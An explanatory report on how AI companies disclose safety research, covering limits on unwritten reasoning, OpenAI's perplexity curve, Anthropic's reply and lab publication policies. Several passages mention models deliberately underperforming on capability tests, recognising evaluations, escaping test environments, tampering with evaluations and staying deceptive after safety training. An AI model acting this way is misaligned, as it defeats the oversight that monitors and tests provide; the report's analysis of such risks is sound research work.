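Having a model reason in writing costs money. In earlier OpenAI research, a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a larger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power. A company that chose it for safety reasons could lose customers to a faster and cheaper rival. People who worry about unreadable reasoning therefore tend to want companies to avoid it together.

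The proposals differ in how precise they are. The 2025 position paper asked developers to evaluate monitorability, report the results and take it into account in their decisions. Adler's red line is stricter but doesn't specify a number. The argument in Astral Codex Ten implies a limit on depth between written tokens, which would apply equally to loops and to ordinary layers. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He has since proposed common limits on development that companies would not cross until they reach a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

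Companies could limit depth with a fixed number instead of a ratio. For example, they could promise that no model would run more than 250 layers in a row between written tokens. Overseers would then know the maximum, but competitors would not learn how far below it a model was, how many different layers it had or whether it looped. The rule would have to define a written token carefully, because otherwise a model could pass activations directly from one step to the next and each step would count as a new start.

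Someone would still have to check the promise, which requires access to the design. The embedded evaluators OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 might be able to check it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, outside assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code and technical documentation as needed. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. An assessor with the source code could count the steps in the longest chain and publish only whether the number was within the limit. Companies could also report to a regulator in confidence, and Constantin notes that the EU's code of practice already calls for a filing to the AI Office that covers what the position paper requests.

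Another possibility is to limit what models can do without written reasoning, regardless of how they do it. A tester would turn off written reasoning and set problems of increasing difficulty, and a model would fail if it solved problems above an agreed level. This would reveal nothing about architecture and would also catch models whose unwritten reasoning improved through pretraining. But companies might find such a limit hard to accept, because it would restrict ordinary progress too. A model that recognised the test could also pass by doing badly on purpose.

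Some researchers doubt that a ban on unreadable reasoning is the right goal. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, studied latent chains of thought, in which a model replaces written reasoning with a few lists of activations. They tried to detect when a model had relied on a hint in mathematics problems and question answering. Their success depended more on the task and on the monitor's access to model internals than on whether the reasoning was written. The tasks were much simpler than the work of a commercial agent. If the result holds for larger systems, giving up written reasoning could weaken oversight less than critics fear, but overseers would need access to weights and activations that companies do not share.

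### How OpenAI measures pretraining

OpenAI's study linked unwritten reasoning to the quality of pretraining. On 22 November 2026, twelve days after it appeared, Pachocki published figures for that quality in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The measure is log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token of a text:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model assigned to each actual next token, based on the tokens before it. If the model always predicted the right token with certainty, every probability would be 1 and L would be 0. Perplexity is e to the power of L. Researchers also call L the pretraining loss or cross-entropy loss.

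The test text is internal OpenAI code that the company keeps out of training. The right-hand column below shows a typical probability for the correct token at each score L, calculated as e^(−L) on the assumption that the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with this level | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
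| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive use of a chain of thought | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics | above 45% |
| A model that Pachocki identifies by its score | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematics problems | 47% |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | Further major abilities, not yet known | about 50% |

These are small improvements in prediction, and Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level. He also expects the next window to make models harder to audit for alignment, and expects models to notice more often when they are being tested or trained. He fears that as soon as 2027, AI could begin making discoveries about pretraining faster than research on monitoring could keep up. The common limits he proposes would use perplexity along with other measurements.

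Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Companies use different test texts and training data. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and it does not reflect the large gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of any text is unpredictable. Near that floor, a tiny improvement in the score could mean a large improvement in the model.

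The way a company divides text into tokens also affects the score. Suppose one tokenizer splits a million-byte file into 300,000 tokens and a model's average error per token is 0.90, for a total error of 270,000. If another tokenizer splits the file into 250,000 tokens and the total error stays the same, the average rises to 1.08, although the model predicts the file equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so part of its own curve may have this problem. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, suggested dividing the total error by the number of bytes instead. In this example, both models would score about 0.39 bits per byte.

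### What competitors learned from the curve

Pachocki admitted that publishing the pretraining figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the need for shared safety measures more important. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says leading companies typically guard such figures closely as trade secrets.

The graph covered models from GPT-3.5 onwards, so a competitor could see when OpenAI's pretraining had improved and when it had not. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although almost three years separated them. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and were much better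 by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model scored better still.

Competitors learn from this that OpenAI has found a way to improve pretraining again and has a stronger model in reserve, which could persuade them to spend more on pretraining themselves. Pachocki attributed the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, with a smaller contribution from automation. He did not explain what the research had found, so competitors did not get the training recipe.

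Most other companies can't calculate how far they are ahead of or behind OpenAI, because they don't have its code to test on. Microsoft has the code and, with OpenAI's permission, reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on the same text with the same token system. Suleyman said this was close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, and acknowledged that Microsoft's access was a special case. For everyone else, the private test text makes the curve less revealing and harder to check. OpenAI also used internal code in 2023 to show that it could forecast GPT-4's final error.

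Calvin argued that the figures couldn't be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI had released them, and urged Anthropic to publish its own. But the release doesn't show that the figures weren't sensitive, because a company may accept commercial harm for a public benefit or a good reputation. OpenAI also chose to publish when the curve made it look strong. A company whose pretraining had stalled could lose more by releasing a similar graph, since investors and customers would see it too.

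The philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had only a small amount of held-out text. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. PYMNTS also notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no sign in the first coverage that any other developer had agreed to the plan.

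### Anthropic's reply

Thezvi expected Anthropic to withhold its figures until at least 14 December, when restrictions on its public statements after its stock market listing would end. Anthropic released its pretraining loss curve on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and released the curve in response. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, which developers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

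He objected mainly that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. He compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which measures a finished model's general ability. The figures for OpenAI's models come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his article.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
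|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. By publishing this, Anthropic also told competitors that it had achieved those gains after pretraining.

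The comparison shows that loss can miss a lot of progress, but not that it is uninformative, because these models date from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had improved little and most gains came from elsewhere. Pachocki had also conceded that perplexity does not capture gains from reasoning, and had proposed combining it with other measurements. The two men disagree mostly about how much weight to give perplexity.

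Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, as Goodhart's law predicts, since a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. For example, a developer close to the limit could train its model on less code, which would keep the model's score on a code test within the limit while the model improved at other things.

A limit on pretraining could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Kaplan cited Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, on which lower is better. They fell as the pretrained models grew larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger models do behave better, a limit on pretraining could make misalignment worse. But Kaplan acknowledged that the models' growing awareness of being tested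 complicates these results.

He preferred a combination of other measures, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, and embedded outside auditors. Companies would also wait before using a new model internally to develop its successor. Most of these measures reveal less about pretraining than a loss curve does, although the auditors would need wide access. Kaplan accepted that models with better pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down. He thought companies could still detect specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they improved their monitoring models at the same rate.

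Kaplan's strongest argument depended on figures that OpenAI had published. Without them, outsiders would have known that o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but not that o3 had the higher loss. The disclosure therefore had scientific value, even though it led a competitor to reject loss as a sufficient basis for a limit. The two curves do not show which company is ahead in pretraining, because nobody has tested both companies' models on the same text.

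On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and some with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He wanted to show that lawmakers can't rely on computing power alone to identify the most capable models, because many recent gains have come from better algorithms. McCandlish admitted that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively. It also made Anthropic look good, since he said the company believed it trained models more efficiently than its rivals, though he could not see their data. He did not give an exact figure for any model or describe the algorithms that made the savings possible.

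## Which kinds of safety research expose little, and which expose a lot?

Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute hurt the company competitively, according to its co-founder. A study of how often Claude flatters its users would do much less harm, because any rival with an account could run the same study. Most safety research falls between these cases, and how much it exposes depends on what readers must know to use or check the result.

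### Four questions about a piece of safety research

1. Does the work need model internals?
2. Does it need the training recipe?
3. Would it also make a rival's model more capable?
4. Can researchers show the result on an open-weight model instead?

Internals matter because they help outsiders reconstruct a model, which is why *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) rates full access to activations and gradients as the riskiest access a company can give an evaluator. The training recipe is a separate question because someone can have a model's weights without knowing how the company trained it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also separates the two, using "white-box" for access to weights, activations and architecture, and "outside-the-box" for access to training data, training details and source code.

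The question about capability comes from an older debate. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) asked safety researchers to show that their work improves the balance between safety and general capability, and preferably to avoid raising capability at all. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments did not reliably predict which safety benchmarks would correlate with capability, so the capability column below is the least certain.

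The grades are this report's own judgements. They apply to research that a company does on its leading model and describes fully enough for others to use and check. Work gets a low grade if it needs neither the internals nor the recipe of that model. It gets a middle grade if it relies on something secret that the company can leave out of the paper, and a high grade if the result makes little sense without the recipe or the architecture. The answers about capability and open-weight models cover how much a rival would gain and whether the company could avoid the exposure by studying a different model.

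One entry in the table, scalable oversight, means supervising a model on work that people can't easily judge, usually with help from other models.

| Kind of work | Internals? | Training recipe? | Raises capability? | Possible on an open-weight model? | Exposure | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluations | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Low | Testers need only prompts and answers |
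| Theory | No | No | Rarely | Needs no model | Low | A proof or argument describes no company's model |
| Deliberately misaligned small models | Only the small model's | Only the small model's | Rarely | Yes | Low | Researchers can disclose everything about a model they built for an experiment |
| Policy documents | No | No | No | Needs no model | Low | They set out rules and thresholds, not methods |
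| Monitoring of reasoning | No, but needs the hidden reasoning | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Middle | The company can publish how much a monitor catches and withhold the reasoning |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | No | Only the classifier's | No, but a good one allows a wider release | Yes | Middle | The design is easy to share, but the training examples are valuable |
| Probes | Yes | No | Rarely | Partly | Middle | The company can publish the formula without the weights, which give away the model's width |
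| Pretraining interventions | No | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | High | The paper has to say what went into the training data or came out of it |
| Safety designed into the architecture | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | High | Explaining why the model is safe means describing how it is built |
| Scalable oversight used in production | No | Yes | Often | Partly | High | The method supplies the reward signal for the company's own training |
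| Measurements tied to scale | No | Yes | Indirectly | Rarely | High | The result is a statement about the model's size, computing power or prediction error |

### Exceptions to the grades

A behavioural evaluation can reveal a lot if it shows an ability that rivals did not know was possible. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Rivals learned that this was achievable and roughly what it cost, but not how Anthropic had trained the model. A test of an unreleased model can reveal new abilities in the same way, and it also tells rivals that the model exists.

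The methods testers use to draw out a model's abilities can be valuable too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that evaluators often fine-tune a model or give it extra software to maximize its performance on a dangerous task. A developer could use what the evaluators learn to build better products. A public benchmark also gives every developer a target. Delaney and colleagues suggest that tests of whether a model can copy itself and operate independently could help anyone build better software agents.

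Policy documents expose little if they stay general. In a safety framework, a company can say what it will do if a model becomes dangerous, without describing any model. A report on whether a particular model meets the framework reveals more. Meta promises such reports in its framework, in as much detail as possible but with redactions to protect trade secrets.

A study of a misaligned model exposes little unless the company builds that model from its best commercial one. Readers would then need to know how the company normally trains the commercial model to judge what the researchers changed.

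When research would expose a lot, companies can also reveal less by running the experiments on a model other than their own, though the results may not apply to their products. For example, a company could study scalable oversight by having two open-weight models debate in front of a human judge.

### What the companies published from 2022 to 2024

If exposure largely determined what companies publish, most of their published work should have low exposure grades. A survey by Delaney and colleagues allows a rough check. They searched company websites and a preprint server for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers in nine categories and none in two others. The last column below matches each category to the nearest grade in the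 table above, but this matching is not part of their survey.

| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences, including for work people struggle to judge | 31 | High |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turn a model's internals into concepts people can understand | 19 | Middle |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Middle |
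| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | Low |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce a model's pursuit of power | 3 | Low |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they "believe" | 3 | Middle |
| Safety by design | Find alternatives to current AI that are safer from the start | 2 | High |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model | 2 | Middle |
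| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models that deceive or misbehave, and study them | 1 | Low |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Low |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model could do | 0 | Middle |

Only 13 of the 80 papers are in categories graded low for exposure, compared with 34 in the middle categories and 33 in the high ones. Human feedback is by far the largest category and the closest to the companies' commercial training.

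This is partly because the categories are broad. A paper on human feedback can give away very little if it describes a speculative idea such as debate or tests a method on an old model. There is also a simpler reason for the 31 papers: companies were already doing a lot of this research to make their models more useful, so they had a lot to publish. Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for each category: the company's reputation, present or future regulation, and whether the work makes its models more useful. They judged usefulness to be the largest benefit of methods such as RLHF.

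Delaney and colleagues call interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish, although it depends on model internals. Companies have published such results on their commercial models. ARI's *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* mentions another example, Anthropic's work tracing the internal reasoning of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Publishing probe designs also exposes little. The designs that Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in January 2026 were strikingly alike, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), so neither company can have gained much of an advantage from the other's paper.

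Delaney and colleagues suspected that companies held back more research on robustness than in any other category, because a paper could show attackers how to get around a defence. A count of ten papers could therefore understate the work considerably. But if they are right, fear of attackers explains the missing papers better than fear of competitors does.

### Three neglected areas

Delaney and colleagues identified three areas with few or no papers where they did not expect the companies' incentives to improve much: model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought these areas might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or universities.

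Model organisms are named after the animals, such as mice, that biologists study when experiments on people would be too difficult or risky. The one model organisms paper in the survey's count showed that models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after standard safety training. Such a study reveals almost nothing about a company's products. Delaney and colleagues instead pointed to bad publicity from building a deceptive model, the risk of encouraging regulation, and legal liability, since a company that has shown how its products might fail could find it harder to deny negligence when one does. These are reasons to avoid the research altogether, so there may have been no results to withhold.

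If several companies' systems interact and cause harm, it may be unclear who is responsible, and no single company gains much from preventing it. Research on this problem, known as multi-agent safety, could require companies to cooperate in testing how their systems behave together. Delaney and colleagues mention competition law and reluctance to discuss trade secrets with competitors as possible obstacles. Secrecy could therefore stop a study before it begins, even though publishing the results would have exposed very little.

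Safety by design may have only two papers because companies had little work to hide, although its high grade makes it appear to fit the secrecy explanation best. The category includes attempts to build AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety, and to define ideas such as agency precisely enough to design systems around them. Even the academic literature had no well-developed alternative to current methods, and the first provably safe systems might be less capable than ordinary ones. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading supporter of the work on agency, moved away from it because it doubted the work would produce useful results in time. Governments were more willing to fund the long-term research, and a British agency committed £59 million to a programme on provable safety.

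Delaney and colleagues also found no company papers on controlling untrusted AIs, but they did not count the subject as neglected. They knew of only one paper anywhere that described itself as control research, and expected companies to take up the subject if outsiders showed that it was promising. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, staff at all three companies were mentoring outside researchers in both control and model organisms. Neither kind of research exposed any more or less than it had before.

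### How reliable are the counts?

The survey's totals depend heavily on how the search worked. A coding error left some papers out of the first version, and that version's total of 61 appears in the summary on the website of IAPS, the think tank that published the survey. The corrected version still missed some research. In the LessWrong discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, one reader checked the data for a field he knew and said that about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work was missing. One of the survey's authors replied that most of the missing papers didn't have the right keywords in their titles and weren't linked on the company's website.

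The zero for multi-agent safety has a similar problem. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, but it did not meet the search criteria. The method also counts a short update the same as a major paper if the company calls both papers.

Counting only formal papers could also underestimate how much work on model organisms a company makes public, because some of it appears only in blog posts. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classified 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, up to 2025, by their titles. Safety's share of Anthropic's output appeared to fall steeply. A reader then pointed out that the count had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place it publishes many of its safety results. One of the missing posts described an open-source copy of a deliberately misaligned model organism.

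### Newer counts

A more recent count by the Future of Life Institute covers publications up to 31 May 2026. It includes technical research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, and excludes capability research, model cards and papers on hallucinations (false statements that models produce).

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
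| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three companies in the earlier survey published 22 of these works in 2023, 34 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Their safety publication grew while they disclosed less about their model designs. The index doesn't divide the totals by category, so it can't show whether the growth came from low-exposure work.

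DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai score zero on the index, yet all three release model weights, so anyone can already read the architecture of those models. If fear of revealing an architecture were the main obstacle to publishing safety research, these companies should find it easier to publish than Anthropic does. They still have training recipes to protect, and some of their safety work may appear in documents that the index excludes. But for at least some of them, little interest in safety research seems a more natural explanation.

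Much of the data behind the index comes from Zach Stein-Perlman, who collected papers up to July 2025. His *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* mostly ignores collaborations with outsiders and doesn't adjust for company size. He had planned to have researchers score each paper for quality but gave up because he expected trouble finding scorers.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses a much broader definition that also covers the reliability of products in use. It counts 383 papers from five companies and 795 from six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while studies of what happens after release were scarce. Adjusted for shared authorship, the counts for misinformation and related abuses such as spam were 8 company papers and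 53 university papers.

Such a study need not reveal anything about a model's architecture or training, so judged by the four questions it would expose little. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, including the risk of lawsuits, since a company's records could show that its product misled or manipulated people. They also found only four papers in their dataset on moderation and filtering, which includes classifiers on inputs and outputs. That scarcity could reflect a fear of helping rivals, a fear of helping attackers, or a lack of academic interest.

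Strauss and colleagues' data do show one sign of commercial secrecy, a fall in public papers on generative AI between 2023 and 2024 that was steepest at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may have held work back for competitive reasons, but they also note that it was shifting its focus from research toward Gemini products, which could have reduced its output without any new secrecy. The fall covers all generative AI research, and Google DeepMind's safety papers, as counted by the Future of Life Institute, fell less steeply, from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025.

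Companies account for a small part of the field. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten major conferences and found 2,182 on AI safety. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (nearly 1,300). Most academics can't see inside closed models, so much of their work must rely on testing outputs or on models whose internals they can access.

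### Why the pattern doesn't show that secrecy is the cause

The size of the academic field suggests that companies may also publish little low-exposure work because universities can do it without access to model internals or secret methods. A company may prefer to have its researchers work on questions that only it can answer, which tend to involve secrets. Companies could then publish more high-exposure than low-exposure research even if they worried a great deal about rivals.

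Companies may also publish little on a topic because nobody has developed a method, as with safety by design, or because they would rather not know the answer, as may be true of some model organisms. Conversely, a large number of papers on human feedback does not prove that companies are open about it, because they may have withheld the most valuable parts.

The same difficulty affects estimates of how much of a company's research is about safety. Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers on generative AI, compared with 12% at the universities. But in the comments on Finke's count, a reader objected that leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. If most capability research stays private, safety will make up a larger share of a company's published papers than of its research as a whole.

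To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers would need to compare finished studies that a company published with finished studies in the same category that it withheld. Only the companies have a complete list of the withheld studies, although current and former employees have described some of them.

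## How do companies decide what to publish, and how much stays inside?

Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind need the company's approval before they publish. Most of the public information about Google's rules comes from press reports, and most of it about OpenAI comes from current and former staff. Anthropic has stated part of its policy itself. Only some of these rules and accounts are specifically about safety research.

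### Google: products before papers

In early 2023, Google decided that researchers could release a paper only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reported the rule, relying on a Washington Post report that cited people familiar with the meeting where Google announced it. Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019 before the success of ChatGPT caught it off guard. One reason for the rule was concern that Google's own papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

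In April 2025 the Financial Times reported stricter publication rules at Google DeepMind, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4.

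DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). In that reply, DeepMind neither confirmed nor denied the embargo.

A six-month embargo gives Google a useful head start. An estimate cited by Bucknall and colleagues suggests that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall by about 40% in six months. But the embargo covered generative AI research in general, so it doesn't show how much safety work Google holds back.

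Secrecy may also make it harder for a company to attract and keep staff. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but its share had fallen to 18.6% by 2025–26, according to figures that the data company Zeki gave Nolan. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. Staff also mentioned cash offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Anthropic generally doesn't publish its capability research, yet in 2025 it hired 22 people in these roles for every one who left, so freedom to publish can't be the main thing researchers look for.

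### OpenAI: conflicting accounts from staff

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing but make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. It also promised to drive the adoption of safety research across the field. By that standard, OpenAI should keep publishing safety research even as it publishes less of its other research.

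Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that the company had many people working on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons. He said most of this work was unpublished and that OpenAI "really should do more to get it out there". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that most of the company's research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, was published. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes both men. Their claims can both be true because Gao was describing a much smaller field than the practical work French-Owen described.

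Staff disagree more directly about whether OpenAI discourages research on existential risk. Gao said he did not feel pressure, but added that his experience might be unusual. Steven Adler, who has since left, said he met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to such risks. The Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in 2024, worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Another former employee said that team had mostly been free to publish.

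Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. He also estimated that only about 16 of about 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Departures on that scale would reduce the number of papers even if OpenAI approved every one. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

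Researchers in policy and economics made similar complaints. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left over what they saw as limits on publishing unflattering findings. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was starting to act as its employer's propaganda arm.

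Soon afterwards Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on "hard subjects". Because OpenAI puts AI into the world, he explained, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes (Landymore, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*). An unnamed former policy researcher had already complained in *On closed-door AI safety research* that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. A company with such a rule would tend to withhold the findings that outside researchers could help with most.

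These accounts mostly describe fear of bad publicity, with little about rivals copying OpenAI's methods. Most come from people who left unhappy, and none lists the papers OpenAI refused to release. OpenAI did release some work, including a set of open-source monitorability tests and, in November 2026, its perplexity figures.

OpenAI wrote in its newer principles, from April 2026, that it expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious alignment and safety problems before going further, according to Euronews (2026). It could do that privately or by publishing.

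### Anthropic: publish safety, withhold capability

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds:

- Capabilities research makes models better at any sort of task, for example through greater efficiency or better reinforcement learning algorithms.
- Alignment capabilities research develops ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, such as RLHF and Constitutional AI.
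- Alignment science tests whether those methods work and tries to understand models, for example through interpretability.

Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up AI progress. Not publishing also keeps useful methods from competitors, so it is unclear from the policy alone which motive matters more. Some evidence suggests the stated motive was sincere, at least at first. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, which meant giving up revenue. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

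Safety and capabilities research overlap where the commercial value is greatest. Anthropic counts RLHF as safety research, although it accepts that such techniques are often "economically valuable". It counts improvements to reinforcement learning algorithms as capabilities research. A fix for reward hacking could belong to either category.

*On closed-door AI safety research* includes accounts from two Anthropic researchers of how the company decides what to publish. In late 2023, one said that company policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The essay's author understood that Anthropic decided case by case, weighing the benefits of publishing against dual-use risks and commercial harm, and leaned towards publishing. In 2025, a lead researcher said that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but that teams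 weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both researchers were anonymous and were describing their own employer, but their accounts are still useful because they admitted that some safety research stays inside.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

For Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies, the best evidence is indirect and comes from what they disclose about their products. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average score fell back to about 41 out of 100, after rising from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. All six of these companies scored lower in 2025 than the year before:

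| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Meta's score halved, and it fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025 among the six companies that the index has covered in all three years. xAI and the image company Midjourney shared the lowest score overall, 14, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 30.

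The trend is less reliable than the individual gaps, because the researchers changed the questions and the group of companies in 2025. Scores also depend on whether a company cooperates. In 2024 the researchers asked developers to submit their own reports, and the developers revealed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. In 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

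Some companies stopped disclosing information they had once published. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported using 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for training, but it gave no figure in 2025. Competition is one reason companies withhold such numbers. OpenAI cited it in 2023 when it kept GPT-4's size and computing power secret, and an Anthropic co-founder said in December 2026 that disclosing even an upper bound on computing power hurt the company.

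IBM scored 95 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the highest score in the index's history. It sells mainly to other businesses and isn't racing to build the most capable models, so it probably has less to lose by disclosing information. The researchers attribute the wide differences in scores to how much each company prioritizes transparency. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and the researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

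The index measures openness about models, which is only loosely related to how much safety research a company publishes. Anthropic scored far below IBM but has published more safety papers than any other company in the Future of Life Institute's count. The two measures agree more closely for xAI and DeepSeek, which have low scores and no safety papers in that count. However, Moonshot's account of the hacking data it removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that a Chinese developer can explain a safety decision in some detail without writing a conventional paper.

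### Why safety research stays inside

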